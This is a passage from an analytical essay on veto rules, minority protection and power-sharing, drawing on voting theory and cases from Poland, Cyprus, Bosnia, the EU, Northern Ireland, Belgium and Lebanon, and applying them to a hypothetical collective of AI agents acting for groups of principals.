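*Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) analyses a rule under which the majority decides unless somebody vetoes the proposal. Under unanimity, every vote against a proposal blocks it, so someone with a slight doubt has the same power as someone who expects serious harm. A separate veto lets doubtful members vote no without stopping the proposal. The paper finds that the rule combines the advantages of majority rule and unanimity, but assumes that the group wants only reforms that leave nobody worse off. By that standard, all ten proposals in the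 running example should fail, because each hurts B.

### Vetoes in proportion to size

In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin introduced the proportional veto core, which gives every group of voters veto power in proportion to its size, so nobody has to decide in advance which groups deserve protection. A coalition with 30% of the voters can rule out roughly the 30% of alternatives that it likes least. Moulin showed that this is the most veto power a rule can give to coalitions of every size without risking that they rule out every alternative.

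The original version ignores whether voters find an alternative acceptable. In an example from Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, almost all voters approve of almost all the alternatives, yet the only one to survive has no approvals at all. Their own version, the disapproval veto core, therefore adds an approval test. A coalition blocks an alternative if both of these conditions hold:

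- The share of alternatives that every member of the coalition strictly prefers to it is greater than 1 minus the coalition's share of the voters.
- No member of the coalition approves of it.

Suppose there are ten alternatives, and a coalition with 30% of the voters ranks them all the same way and approves of none. It can block an alternative only if it prefers more than 70% of the list, or at least eight alternatives, to that one. It blocks its worst alternative, because it prefers nine others, and its second worst, because it prefers eight. It cannot block its third worst, because it prefers only seven. A coalition with 10% of the voters cannot block anything, because it would have to prefer more than nine alternatives to the one it wants to block, and there are only nine others.

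The strict inequality keeps the groups' vetoes from eliminating every alternative. If ten groups, each with 10% of the voters, could each rule out a different one of ten alternatives, none would be left. Dong and colleagues describe the rule as a game in which each of n voters has slightly less than 1/n of the money needed to buy out all the alternatives, so a group of 30% can afford slightly less than 30% of them.

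The basic rule can accept alternatives that very few voters support. Dong and colleagues considered doubling everyone's veto budget, which would ensure that at least half the voters approve of every surviving alternative, but would also double the power of every small group. They prefer an approval-weighted version, which measures a coalition's size as a fraction of the alternative's supporters instead of all voters. This gives the same guarantee but increases the power of small groups much less. The table assumes that there are ten alternatives and that everyone outside the coalition approves of all of them.

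| Coalition's share of voters | Blocked under the basic rule | Blocked under the approval-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 1 | 2 |
| 30% | 2 | 4 |
| 40% | 3 | 6 |

Both rules only exclude alternatives, so the collective still has to choose among the rest. The ten proposals in the running example make 1,024 possible packages. Under the basic rule, B can block every package in which each of its members loses 11 or more. If A then picks its favourite from what remains, it takes the seven ordinary proposals and one high-stakes proposal, for a total of 180.

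Under the approval-weighted rule, if A's 60 members approve of the packages and C's do not, B can also block those that leave each of its members worse off by 9 or 10. A's favourite is then the seven ordinary proposals alone, which give the best total, 210. This is a good result for a rule that uses only rankings and approvals, but it is somewhat lucky, because if C's members approved too, A would be equally happy with six ordinary proposals and one high-stakes one, which give 150.

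Dong and colleagues tested several rules on five datasets, including 319 choices among AI-written answers to ethical questions and 60 cases built from a survey on who should receive kidneys. A rule requiring approval from half the voters accepted an option that a minority should have been able to block in 50 of the 319 choices and 37 of the 60 kidney cases. In every kidney case and all nine political elections in the data, the basic veto rule made the opposite error and accepted at least one option that most voters rejected.

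The approval-weighted rule had neither problem, but the proofs guarantee this, so the experiments are not independent evidence for it. The experiments are more useful for measuring how restrictive the rule is. It accepted roughly as many options as the simple approval threshold, so the extra protection for minorities ruled out few additional options.

All of this assumes that voters report their views truthfully. B's agents could disapprove of everything and rank first whatever would be most useful in bargaining. The rules are also vulnerable to decoys, because they limit how many alternatives a group can block. Suppose A adds ten alternatives to a list of ten, and B ranks all the new ones below the originals. B can then block five of the 20, but all five will be decoys, and B will no longer block the two alternatives it could have blocked before.

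### The price of protection

A collective may want some minority protection without giving every group its full share of vetoes. *k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) studies a family of voting rules with a setting k, which ranges from 1 to the number of options. Each voter ranks the options, gives a point to each of their top k, and then casts k vetoes. A veto removes one point from the voter's lowest-ranked remaining option. If that option has no points left, it is eliminated and the veto applies to the voter's next lowest. Whatever remains after all the vetoes wins.

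Suppose six voters rank three plans in the order X, Y, Z, and four rank them Z, Y, X. If k is 1, X starts with 6 points, Z with 4 and Y with none. The majority's six vetoes are enough to remove Z and Y, so X wins. If k is 2, Y starts with 10 points because everyone ranks it first or second. The minority now has eight vetoes, which are enough to remove X. The majority removes Z, so Y wins as the compromise.

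Kizilkaya and Kempe prove that an option cannot win if more than 1/k of the voters rank it last, so a higher k protects smaller groups. Blocking an option takes more than half the voters when k is 2, and more than 10% when there are ten options and k is 10.

They measure the loss with a model in which voters and options are points in space, and an option is worse for a voter the farther away it is. In the worst case, the winner's total distance from the voters is 3 times that of the best option when k is 1, 5 times when k is 2, and 19 times when k is 10 and there are ten options. These are upper limits, so a typical loss may be much smaller. The trade-off disappears if the collective cares only about the worst-off voter, because the winner's distance from its farthest voter is never more than 3 times the smallest possible, for any k.

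### What vetoes are used for

A veto can serve at least four purposes, and the recorded vote is the same in each case:

- Protection: the holder blocks a proposal because it would suffer serious harm.
- Hold-up: the holder blocks a proposal it could accept, to win a concession on something else.
- Outside bribery: someone outside the collective pays the holder to block.
- Blame avoidance: other members also dislike the proposal, but support it in public and let the holder block it.

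The political scientist Arend Lijphart argued in 1977 that minorities would seldom use vetoes. According to McCulloch, he thought that having a veto would make a group feel secure, and that each group would see the danger of deadlock and of others using vetoes against it. Some veto holders do show restraint. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) cite the common view that Canada's Senate keeps its absolute veto partly by hardly using it. The four cases below, in which holders could use their vetoes any number of times, are less encouraging.

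| Veto | Who can block | Subjects | Who judges whether the veto is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 1652–1791 | Any one deputy | Everything | Nobody |
| Cyprus, 1960–1963 | Either community's leader or its members of parliament | Fixed lists | Nobody, if the subject is on the list |
| Bosnia, entity voting | Members from either of two regions | Everything | Nobody |
| Bosnia, vital-interest veto | Most delegates of one of three peoples | Anything they declare vital | Constitutional Court |
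| European Union | Any member state | Foreign policy, sanctions and some other fields | Nobody |

### Poland's liberum veto

In the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could end the session by objecting. This first happened in 1652. Because a session's laws had to pass together, the objection also cancelled everything the Sejm had already agreed in that session. This is like letting one member of B cancel all ten proposals by objecting to the last.

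About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and roughly a third passed nothing, mostly because of the veto. Under King Augustus III (1733–1763), only one Sejm passed any laws. The nobles valued the veto as protection for their liberties against the king and each other. But nobody had to give a reason that others could test, so no one can count how many objections were sincere.

Foreign powers, including Russia, Prussia and France, often bribed deputies to break up sessions, and in 1768 Russia made the Sejm accept a treaty that guaranteed the veto. The Sejm could avoid the veto only by meeting as a confederation, which decided by majority. Poland abolished the veto in its constitution of May 1791, but its neighbours had divided up the whole country by 1795. Poland also had a small army, weak finances and powerful magnates, so the veto was not the only cause of its collapse.

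If any one person can block a proposal, a briber only has to pay whoever will accept the least. Individual vetoes are dangerous for agents even without bribery, because a single error can block a proposal. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of wrongly vetoing a proposal, through a mistake or a manipulated instruction, and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Requiring 16 of B's 30 agents to agree on a veto makes accidental blocking extremely unlikely, unless the agents run on the same model and make the same mistake.

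### Cyprus, 1960 to 1963

The 1960 constitution of Cyprus divided citizens into a Greek and a Turkish community. The European Stability Initiative's *Wine, dog food and Bosnian clichés* explains that Armenians, Maronites and Latins, who belonged to neither, had to join one of the two. The Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president could each veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Laws on taxes, municipalities and elections needed separate majorities among the 35 Greek Cypriot and 15 Turkish Cypriot members of parliament, so eight Turkish Cypriot members in a parliament of 50 could defeat a tax law.

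The few uses of these vetoes did a lot of damage. In 1961 the vice-president vetoed a plan for mixed army units, and Turkish Cypriot members voted down tax legislation. The army veto arguably protected the smaller community, which was worried about a mixed army under mainly Greek Cypriot command. The tax vote was closer to hold-up, because Turkish Cypriot members used their power to block taxes to press the government to keep its promises on civil-service posts and separate municipalities.

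The veto over taxes was an effective way to apply pressure because the old tax law had expired. The majority can usually wait if a veto leaves the existing law in force, but if the law lapses without agreement, the veto holder can immediately harm everyone. A collective of agents that renews its budget every week would face this problem at each renewal, so the previous budget should continue until the members agree on another.

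In November 1963 President Makarios proposed thirteen constitutional amendments, some of which would have removed the vetoes and separate majorities. Fighting began in December, and Turkish Cypriots stopped taking part in the government, for reasons the two sides still dispute. McCulloch cites Cyprus as an example of a veto that was too restricted and helped cause a collapse. The tax dispute fits this reading, since a group that cannot veto what it cares about may block something else. Many Greek Cypriots thought instead that the vetoes were far too strong. The case cannot settle the question, because it covers only three years in one country with armed groups and two interested neighbours.

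### Bosnia's two vetoes

Bosnia and Herzegovina consists mainly of two regions, called entities. Most people in Republika Srpska are Serbs, and most in the Federation are Bosniaks or Croats. The constitution that ended the war in 1995 contains two vetoes.

The first is entity voting, which requires a majority in either house of parliament to include at least a third of the members from each entity. Otherwise, the house's leaders have three days to find an agreement. A second vote then passes the law by simple majority, unless at least two thirds of one entity's members vote against it. In the lower house, 10 of the 14 members from Republika Srpska can therefore block a law that the other 32 members support. In the upper house, four of Republika Srpska's five delegates are enough.

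Begić's *The Dayton Concept of Performing Legislative and Other Functions* describes two laws that Bosnia needed to buy Covid-19 vaccines quickly. The lower house passed both unanimously in February 2021. In the upper house, nine delegates voted in favour, one abstained and four, all from Republika Srpska, voted against. The laws failed in March and again in April.

Begić cites a count of 156 laws that entity voting stopped between 1997 and 2007, 136 of them for lack of support from Republika Srpska and 20 for lack of support from the Federation. Another 55 failed between December 2018 and mid-2021. Bahtić-Kunrath (2011), in *Of veto players and entity-voting*, analysed the laws parliament passed and rejected between 2006 and 2010. She concludes that members from both entities used the veto to "hijack" parliament for exclusive ethnic interests, and that laws connected with European integration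 faced severe obstacles.

Whether this was protection depends on what counts as harm. Begić, a strong critic of the system, says the 55 laws had nothing to do with the position of the entities or the rights of their peoples. But Bosnian Serb parties have often used entity voting to weaken the central state, and many of their voters see a stronger state as the harm the veto should prevent. That view is plausible for a law that moves powers to the centre, but much weaker for one that speeds up the purchase of vaccines.

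Under the vital-interest veto, a majority of the Bosniak, Croat or Serb delegates in the upper house can declare that a proposal would destroy a vital interest of their people. If a committee cannot resolve the dispute within five days, the Constitutional Court decides. According to McCulloch, the court ruled on nine cases between 1996 and 2013 and upheld the veto in four, three for Bosniaks and one for Croats. It rejected the other five, so its review limited the veto in practice.

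Serb delegates have never used the vital-interest veto. Begić explains that they do not need to, because entity voting lets them block the same laws without going to court. There were only nine cases against 156 partly because parties choose the easier veto when they have two, so the difference is not enough to conclude that court review discourages abuse. Nobody knows how often they would go to court if entity voting did not exist.

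Bosnia's many vetoes may make it look worse than it is. In a master's thesis, *Multiple Veto-Players in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, Golubev (2023) counts eight veto players, but some of them probably want the same things, and Tsebelis argues that such players add no further obstacle. The European Stability Initiative points out that the country had seen no serious conflict in more than two decades and that governments had changed often. It mainly credits federalism, proportional elections and flexible ethnic quotas. The vetoes may still have helped by persuading all sides to accept the peace, though they have had serious drawbacks.

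Any veto that belongs to a named group also raises the problem of who counts as a member. Bosnian candidates declare their own ethnicity, which avoids intrusive tests but could let outsiders take over a group's veto. If 31 members of A registered as members of B, they would be a majority of the enlarged group and could stop it from using its veto. Bosnia also excludes people who belong to none of the three peoples, including Jews and Roma, from the upper house. 50 Shades of Federalism's *The Discrimination of the “Others” in Bosnia and Herzegovina* reports three rulings in which the European Court of Human Rights found that such rules violate the right to stand for election. In the running example, C would be similarly excluded if only A and B had vetoes.

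### Unanimity in the European Union

Most EU foreign-policy decisions need the agreement of all 27 governments, so each has a veto. In 2022 Hungary delayed an embargo on Russian oil until the others exempted oil that arrived by pipeline. Hungary was largely protecting itself, since it has no coast and depended on that pipeline. But it also insisted that the EU remove the head of the Russian Orthodox Church from the same package of sanctions, a demand unrelated to its energy supply.

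A clearer case of suspected hold-up came in December 2023, when Hungary threatened to block the opening of EU membership talks with Ukraine. The day before the summit, the European Commission released about €10 billion in funds it had withheld from Hungary over concerns about the independence of its courts. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, then left the room while the other 26 leaders approved the talks. The Commission said that Hungary had met its conditions, so the timing suggests a trade but does not prove one. Euronews' *Passerelles, 7. cikk, kávészünetek* (2026) lists such "coffee breaks" among the ways the EU gets around a veto.

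Many EU sanctions on Russia expire after six months unless member states renew them unanimously. As with taxes in Cyprus, this favours anyone willing to let the deadline pass. *One Against 26* (Robert Lansing Institute, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Slovakia alone blocked a plan to extend part of the sanctions for twelve months at a time. Slovakia then refused to renew the sanctions at all unless the EU took two Russian businessmen, Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, off the list, according to *Slovakia Blocks EU Russia Sanctions Rollover* (Kenyon, 2026). France offered to drop Usmanov as a compromise. With a day left, the governments extended the sanctions by one week to continue bargaining.

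No vital Slovak interest seems to have depended on those two men, so this looks like hold-up. The Robert Lansing Institute, a strongly critical think tank, argues that Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, was serving Moscow's interests. A government can agree with an outside power without receiving anything from it, so this is not evidence of bribery. One weakness of vetoes that need no justification is that they make bribery hard to distinguish from agreement.

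Blame avoidance became easier to see after Orbán lost office in 2026. In July, *ΕΕ* (2026), from the Greek news site Enikos, reported that other governments had lost their "alibi" and that Greece, Austria and others were now openly holding up the next sanctions package because of their own national interests. Other governments may therefore have shared some of the opposition that people had attributed to Hungary. If agents recorded their votes before seeing any others, as already suggested to guard against conformity, the record would also show who else objected.

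By the start of September 2026, eleven EU member states were demanding an end to "obstructive" foreign-policy vetoes, according to Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026). The treaties let governments move some decisions to qualified majority, but only if they all agree. Governments have sometimes used another legal route. In December 2025, they used an emergency economic provision, which needs only a qualified majority, to keep Russian central-bank assets frozen without a vote every six months. If agents can choose the procedure for their own proposals, a majority could avoid a minority's veto in the same way.

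### Who certifies a vital interest?

If a veto covers only vital interests, someone has to decide which interests are vital. The group knows most about its own losses but has a reason to overstate them, while the majority has a reason to deny them. A fixed list of subjects avoids case-by-case judgement, but it leaves out harms that nobody foresaw and does not distinguish small changes from large ones. For example, "changes to the computing budget" would cover both a 1% cut and a cut that closes a laboratory.

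*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) argues that a group's own view of its interests should not be enough to justify a veto, because blocking a proposal also affects everyone else. The group should have to give reasons that others could reasonably accept. The article suggests human-rights law as a practical standard, and suggests that an equality or human-rights commission may be a better judge than a court. McCulloch prefers to let groups raise any subject, as long as they explain the harm and the threshold for using the veto is high enough to make parties cooperate.

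Any such judge needs protection from the majority, and *Judicial Power and Consociational Federation* (2018) points out that vetoes can help provide it. If punishing a court requires several groups to agree, the court is safe unless it angers all of them at once. Bosnia's Constitutional Court also has three foreign judges among its nine members, so none of the country's three peoples controls it.

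Certification may be easier for agents than for ethnic groups, since agents' disputes will more often be about measurable things. A collective could allow a veto whenever a proposal would cut any principal's computing time by more than a fifth, and have software check the figure. This would not work for harms that are hard to quantify, such as the loss of confidential data or of a favourable place in a queue. For these, the collective could give each protected group a few vetoes a year without asking for reasons, and require an independent assessor to approve any more. It would still need to limit the number of proposals, or the majority could submit decoys until a group had used up the vetoes that need no approval.

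## Power-sharing in offices and joint government

A group with a veto can stop a decision, but the majority still chooses what to propose, spends the money and checks its own accounts. Power-sharing guarantees several groups a part in that work, through offices or joint decisions. Arend Lijphart's model, which he called consociational democracy, has four elements:

- Joint executive: leaders of all the main groups govern together.
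- Proportionality: groups receive seats, public jobs and money roughly in line with their size.
- Group autonomy: each group runs its own affairs, such as schools.
- Mutual veto: each group can block decisions that threaten its vital interests.

The elements of power-sharing depend on each other. In a joint cabinet that decides by majority, for example, the smaller partners can lose every vote unless they also have a veto.

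Lijphart (2012) argues that in a society as divided as Northern Ireland, majority rule means "majority dictatorship and civil strife". His early work mostly described how leaders behaved. In *Power-sharing*, Bormann, Cederman and colleagues point out that Switzerland's constitution does not require its grand coalition. Lijphart later turned to formal rules, and his essay *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies* (2004) recommends requiring the cabinet to be shared among ethnic groups or among parties.

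### Appeals across groups

A politician who holds a post by quota needs support from only one group. The political scientist Donald Horowitz favours rules that make politicians seek votes from other groups before an election, an approach called centripetalism. In Nigeria, for example, a winning presidential candidate needs at least a quarter of the vote in two thirds of the states, so no region can elect a president alone.

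A majority party's incentive to cooperate with minority parties can fade. *Ethnic Power Sharing* (Horowitz, 2014) describes how Malaysia's leading Malay party allied with Chinese and Indian parties in the 1950s because it needed their votes against a Malay rival. The leading party later gained influence over constituency boundaries, which packed Chinese voters into a few large districts, and the minority partners lost much of their say.

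In the running example, group A has 60 of 100 votes and stays united, so it never needs B's support. Suppose a Nigerian-style rule also required each proposal to win votes from a quarter of B, or eight members. A would then need B's support, but it could get it by giving eight members slightly more than they lose, which is 8 in total on an ordinary proposal and 24 on a high-stakes one. Both sums are far below A's gain of 60, so all ten proposals would still pass, and the other 22 members of B would lose 16 each. Appeals across groups protect a minority better when they offer a policy that benefits all its members, but agents that can give computing time to individual principals could win the votes while giving up less.

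### Fixed quotas and shares that follow votes

A fixed quota reserves an office for a named group regardless of election results. Lebanon's president, for example, is always a Maronite Christian. Other systems give posts to any party with enough votes. Under South Africa's interim constitution of 1994, every party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim places in the cabinet. Levitsky and Ziblatt note that this was a temporary concession to secure the transition from apartheid.

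A fixed quota is safer for a group that expects to shrink or to miss votes. Shares based on votes adjust as groups change, and the rules don't have to list the groups.

The usual formula for such shares is the d'Hondt method. It divides each bloc's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives each post in turn to the bloc with the next-highest result. The table applies it to the three groups in the running example.

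| Votes divided by | A (60) | B (30) | C (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 1.4 |

The ten highest results are 60, 30, 30, 20, 15, 15, 12 and three 10s, so A gets six posts, B three and C one. This matches their sizes exactly, but d'Hondt often favours large blocs. With seven posts, A would get five, B two and C none.

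The Sainte-Laguë method, which divides by 1, 3, 5 and so on, would allot the seven posts 4, 2 and 1. But if A split into five lists of 12, it would win five posts instead of four. Under D'Hondt, a bloc never gains posts by splitting, which is an advantage when agents can register new lists in seconds.

The value of the posts depends on their powers. On a board that decides by majority, B would still lose, by six votes to three instead of 60 to 30. B gains only if each officeholder controls a separate field.

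Suppose each of the ten proposals falls under a different office, whose holder can block it, and only B's officeholders want to block any of them. The blocs choose offices in the order of their d'Hondt results, with ties going to the larger bloc. A chooses first and second, B chooses third, sixth and ninth, and C chooses last.

| Offices for the three high-stakes proposals | Proposals that pass | Group A | Group B | Total |
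|---|---|---|---|---|
| B holds all three | Seven ordinary | +420 | −210 | +210 |
| A takes two and B takes one | Five ordinary, two high-stakes | +420 | −330 | +90 |

A gains 420 either way, so it loses nothing by leaving B the offices that B needs most. But because A chooses first, it can threaten to take two of them unless B gives it something in return. Letting the smaller blocs choose first would remove that threat without changing how many posts each bloc gets.

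### Evidence from many countries

Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017), in *Safeguarding Democracy*, tested whether power-sharing helps democracies survive. They used data on 19 kinds of rule in 180 countries and grouped the rules into three types:

- Inclusive rules require joint government. They include mandatory coalitions, mutual vetoes, reserved offices and seats, and mixed armed forces.
- Dispersive rules give powers and elections to regional governments.
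- Constraining rules limit whoever is in power. They include judicial review, secure tenure for judges and religious freedom.

Using data from 1975 to 2015, the study tested whether each country that was a democracy in a given year was still one five years later. Its main model covered 2,259 country-years and controlled for income, ethnic diversity, past breakdowns and other factors. The average chance of survival was 95.1%. An increase of one standard deviation in constraining rules raised it to 97.5%, which roughly halves the risk of breakdown. Inclusive and dispersive rules had no significant effect.

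The results differed for democracies that had emerged from a civil war in the previous ten years. The next table compares countries at the 10th percentile of each scale with countries at the 90th.

| Type of rule | Change in the five-year chance of survival after a civil war |
|---|---|
| Constraining | +20.9% |
| Inclusive | +8.3% |
| Dispersive | −19.7% |

These estimates come from only 31 periods of democracy. Two post-war democracies with above-average inclusion broke down, Lebanon in 1976 and Pakistan in 1999, and a few more failures could have changed the result. In one additional test, inclusive rules made democracy less likely to survive in countries with no current or recent civil war. This is a reason for caution about using such rules in collectives of agents, whose principals will rarely be recovering from anything like a war.

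The categories are also rather broad. The inclusive scale combines offices with vetoes, so it cannot show which of the two helped. The constraining scale includes a ban on ethnic parties, which could well harm a minority.

In *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building*, Sambanis (2020) also points out that Graham and colleagues recorded written rules even where nobody followed them. Their data therefore rank Cyprus among the most inclusive countries from 1975 to 2010, although Turkish Cypriots took no part in its government. When Sambanis repeated the analysis with a different civil war dataset, the estimated effects changed greatly. He concludes that the effect of power-sharing on democratic survival remains unsettled.

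In *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*, Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016) found that only constraining rules make civil war less likely to begin or recur. They argue that constraints such as courts and civil liberties protect ordinary members of a minority, whereas the other types of power-sharing mainly serve political elites.

Bormann and colleagues compared written rules with the ethnic groups that actually held government office. Inclusive rules brought more groups into government, which made rebellion by excluded groups less likely but fighting between the governing partners more likely. The two effects roughly cancelled out, which may explain why inclusion can seem to have no effect.

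All these studies measure stability, one of the four tests for a protective device. None measures whether a minority lost less from the government's decisions, so they provide little evidence about protection.

### Who adopts power-sharing

Countries do not adopt power-sharing at random, which makes its effects hard to measure. Suppose it halves the risk of war, but only countries with a 40% risk adopt it, while the others have a 10% risk. War then breaks out in 20% of the countries that share power and 10% of those that don't, so power-sharing looks harmful even though it reduces the risk.

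*Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* models governments' decision to share power. It finds that they share power when they expect conflict and that, after allowing for this, sharing reduces conflict. *Power-Sharing Coalitions and Ethnic Armed Conflict* similarly argues that leaders form larger coalitions when they are less sure what threats they face.

Selection can also make power-sharing look better than it is, because groups that already cooperate may agree to it more easily. Graham and colleagues reduced these problems by measuring rules five years before the outcome and predicting them from colonial history and geography. Sambanis doubts that any available method fully isolates power-sharing's effect.

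Horowitz finds that only about 20 of the 78 countries with serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010 adopted even one lasting form of power-sharing in central government. Nine of these arrangements survived for more than five years, and between four and six achieved a reasonable degree of sustained sharing. Majorities prefer majority rule and usually accept guarantees for others only when they themselves are temporarily weak. Nigeria adopted its rule for presidential elections in 1978, when no group knew which would be the next victim of ethnic conflict. A collective of agents should therefore settle such rules at the start, before its principals know who will be in the majority.

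### Northern Ireland

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 set up a joint government for unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. A first minister and a deputy first minister, one from each side, have equal powers, and neither can hold office without the other. The parties receive most of the other ministries according to how many Assembly seats they hold, under a formula called the D'Hondt method.

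Members of the Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other. Under the original rules, any 30 of the 108 members could sign a petition of concern to require that a measure have support from both main groups. The measure could then pass with a majority of each group, or with 60% of all votes and at least 40% in each group.

Parties used the petition more than 100 times between 2011 and 2016. Most of them came from the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), which had enough seats to file one alone. In November 2015 the Assembly voted 53 to 52 in favor of same-sex marriage, but a DUP petition blocked it. The petition was meant to protect the two communities from each other, but the DUP used it here on a question that divided people within both.

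A 2022 act of the UK parliament reformed the procedure. A petition now needs 30 members from at least two parties, who must confirm it after a 14-day wait. The Assembly has had 90 seats since 2017, and no party won 30 of them in 2022, so even the old rule would have required cooperation.

The reform left the stronger veto in place. Either side's largest party can still stop the executive by resigning or refusing to nominate, because neither first minister can serve alone. Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, did this in January 2017 over a costly heating subsidy, and the executive did not return for three years. The DUP did it in February 2022 over trade rules that followed Britain's departure from the EU. Some ministers stayed as caretakers until October, and then civil servants ran the departments. The parties restored the executive in February 2024, with Michelle O'Neill as the first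 nationalist first minister.

Northern Ireland had no full executive for about ten of the 24 years from December 1999, counting earlier suspensions. The DUP's boycott resembles hold-up because the Assembly could not change the trade rules it opposed, though many unionists saw those rules as a threat to their place in the United Kingdom. Peace has lasted since the agreement, but the main ceasefires came before it, so joint government cannot be the only cause. Horowitz adds that the settlement left contentious ethnic issues unresolved.

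### Belgium

Since 1970 Belgium's constitution has required equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, with a possible exception for the prime minister. Dutch speakers are about 60% of the population, so this quota gives French speakers more than their proportional share.

Giving two groups equal numbers of ministers doesn't guarantee that each group's ministers represent most of that group. In Belgium, a single French-speaking party held all the French-speaking posts in the cabinet from 2014 to 2018, although it had won only 20 of the 63 French-speaking seats in the lower house.

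The alarm-bell procedure lets either language group pause a bill. If three quarters of a group's members in one house declare that a bill could seriously damage relations between the communities, parliament suspends work on it. The cabinet then has 30 days to propose a solution. Both groups have equal numbers in the cabinet, which usually decides by consensus.

Members have used the procedure only twice. French speakers invoked it in 1985 over a college in Limburg, and in 2010 over a plan to split an electoral district around Brussels. The government had already resigned when they invoked it in 2010, and the parties settled that dispute during the next coalition talks. Two uses in more than half a century could mean that the threat alone produces compromise. But parties also settle most such questions before a bill is written, so it is hard to know how much the procedure contributes.

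A larger drawback is the time Belgium's parties take to form a government. They took 541 days after the 2010 election, 494 after the 2019 election and almost eight months after the June 2024 election. In the Brussels region, where a government normally needs a majority in both language groups, the parties didn't reach agreement until February 2026, more than 600 days after the June 2024 election.

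Power-sharing only partly explains Belgium's deadlocks. The country also has many parties, almost all of which compete in only one language community. Caretaker governments keep the country running because parliament can release money month by month based on the previous budget. This eases the pressure on minorities, but it lets everyone hold out longer. Horowitz notes that Belgium has dealt with its deadlocks by moving more powers to the regions, leaving less to share at the centre.

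### Lebanon

Lebanon divides its highest offices by religion. Under an unwritten pact of 1943, the president is a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Christians at first had six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims, a ratio that drew on the 1932 census. The Taif Agreement of 1989, which helped end a 15-year civil war, gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats and moved power from the president to the cabinet.

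Lebanon has not held an official census since 1932, partly because a new count would reopen the argument over each sect's share of offices. The Taif Agreement called for a gradual end to sectarian politics, but the leaders who would have to end it owe their positions to the present system.

Leaders of the main sects have used their shares of the state to reward followers with public jobs, contracts and services. This patronage can make a minority's members depend on the leader who is supposed to represent them. Someone who got a job through a sectarian party has a reason not to vote against it, even if it governs badly. In one notorious example, governments covered the public electricity company's losses for decades while households relied on private generators, because the governing parties could not agree on reforms that threatened one another's interests.

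The system also gives many people the power to block decisions. Important cabinet decisions need the approval of two thirds of the ministers, and a government falls if more than a third resign. In January 2011 Hezbollah and its allies brought down the government by withdrawing 11 of the 30 ministers. Lebanon had no president from May 2014 to October 2016, or from October 2022 to January 2025. After the Beirut port explosion of August 2020 the government resigned, and its replacement took 13 months to form, during a financial collapse.

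In September 2020 a prime minister-designate gave up forming a government, partly because the two main Shia parties insisted on choosing the finance minister, whose signature most spending decrees need. They argued that choosing the minister gave Shia a share in executive decisions alongside the Maronite president and the Sunni prime minister. Such an office is valuable because its holder can also block other ministers' work.

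Lebanon's wars, foreign interference and bank losses have causes besides power-sharing. Horowitz might also favour one feature of its electoral system. Voters of every sect in a district choose among all its candidates, so a candidate may need support from other sects. Joseph Aoun's election as president in January 2025 and the formation of a full government a month later showed that the deadlock can end. But both followed a war with Israel that had weakened Hezbollah, one of the main parties, so they are poor evidence that the system corrects itself.

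### What an office would be among agents

An agent has no use for a title or a salary, so an office matters only for the powers it gives its holder. Four of these seem most relevant.

| Office | What the holder can do | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Decide which proposals reach a vote and when | Bury opponents' proposals |
| Audit | Read logs and check votes against principals' wishes | Expose private instructions |
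| Budget | Approve payments or computing time | Hold up spending or favour friends |
| Tool permissions | Grant or withdraw an agent's access to data, payments and other tools | Disable opponents' agents |

Audit looks like the best office to reserve for a minority. An auditor from B could find misdirected payments and agents that voted against their principals' wishes, but could not block anything. Northern Ireland and Lebanon suffered most from offices whose holders could stop everyone else's work. The cross-country evidence for courts and other constraints also supports this choice, though a log auditor is very different from a constitutional court.

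A collective could require approval from an officeholder in each of two groups before giving an agent a permission such as access to the treasury. Withdrawing a permission should need only one approval, because a malfunctioning agent can do a lot of damage while two officeholders negotiate. But one group could then switch off the other's agents just before a vote. To prevent this, any agent that loses its permissions should keep its vote, or its principal should be able to vote directly.

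### Group labels, outsiders and leaders

Fixed quotas can remain in place after the group sizes they were based on have changed, as in Lebanon. If C grew from 10 members to 30 while B shrank to 10, a fixed allocation would still give B three posts and C one. D'Hondt would give C three and B one at the next allocation.

Groups can still change under power-sharing. In Northern Ireland, the number of Assembly members registered as "other" rose from 8 of 108 in 1998 to 18 of 90 in 2022. Horowitz describes how the Netherlands and Austria returned to ordinary majority politics after class and religious divisions weakened. Group labels among AI agents may change even more easily, since they will often reflect a dispute over a resource, which ends when the resource is gone.

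Power-sharing gives less say to people who fit no recognised group. In Northern Ireland, the votes of "other" members count towards the total but not towards the separate tests for unionists and nationalists. In November 2001 three members of the cross-community Alliance party briefly registered as unionists so that David Trimble could be re-elected first minister. Every seat in Lebanon's parliament belongs to a religious category, so a candidate who rejects them all has no seat to run for.

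Among agents, the simplest remedy is to let principals form any list they like before each allocation. With ten posts, d'Hondt guarantees one to any list with more than an eleventh of the votes, or about 9%. C's ten members would still get their post if they formed a list only for this purpose, but if each stood alone, they would get nothing, and A would get seven posts and B three. Principals with unusual interests therefore need to find one another, which their agents could probably do for them.

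Graham and colleagues warn that inclusive rules can protect political elites at ordinary citizens' expense. *Peace for our time*, a study of peace agreements in Africa and Asia, found fewer deaths from violence outside the agreement when deals gave posts to particular leaders. It also found that broader structural reforms made post-war rebellion easier. Giving leaders posts may thus bring peace without necessarily benefiting their followers.

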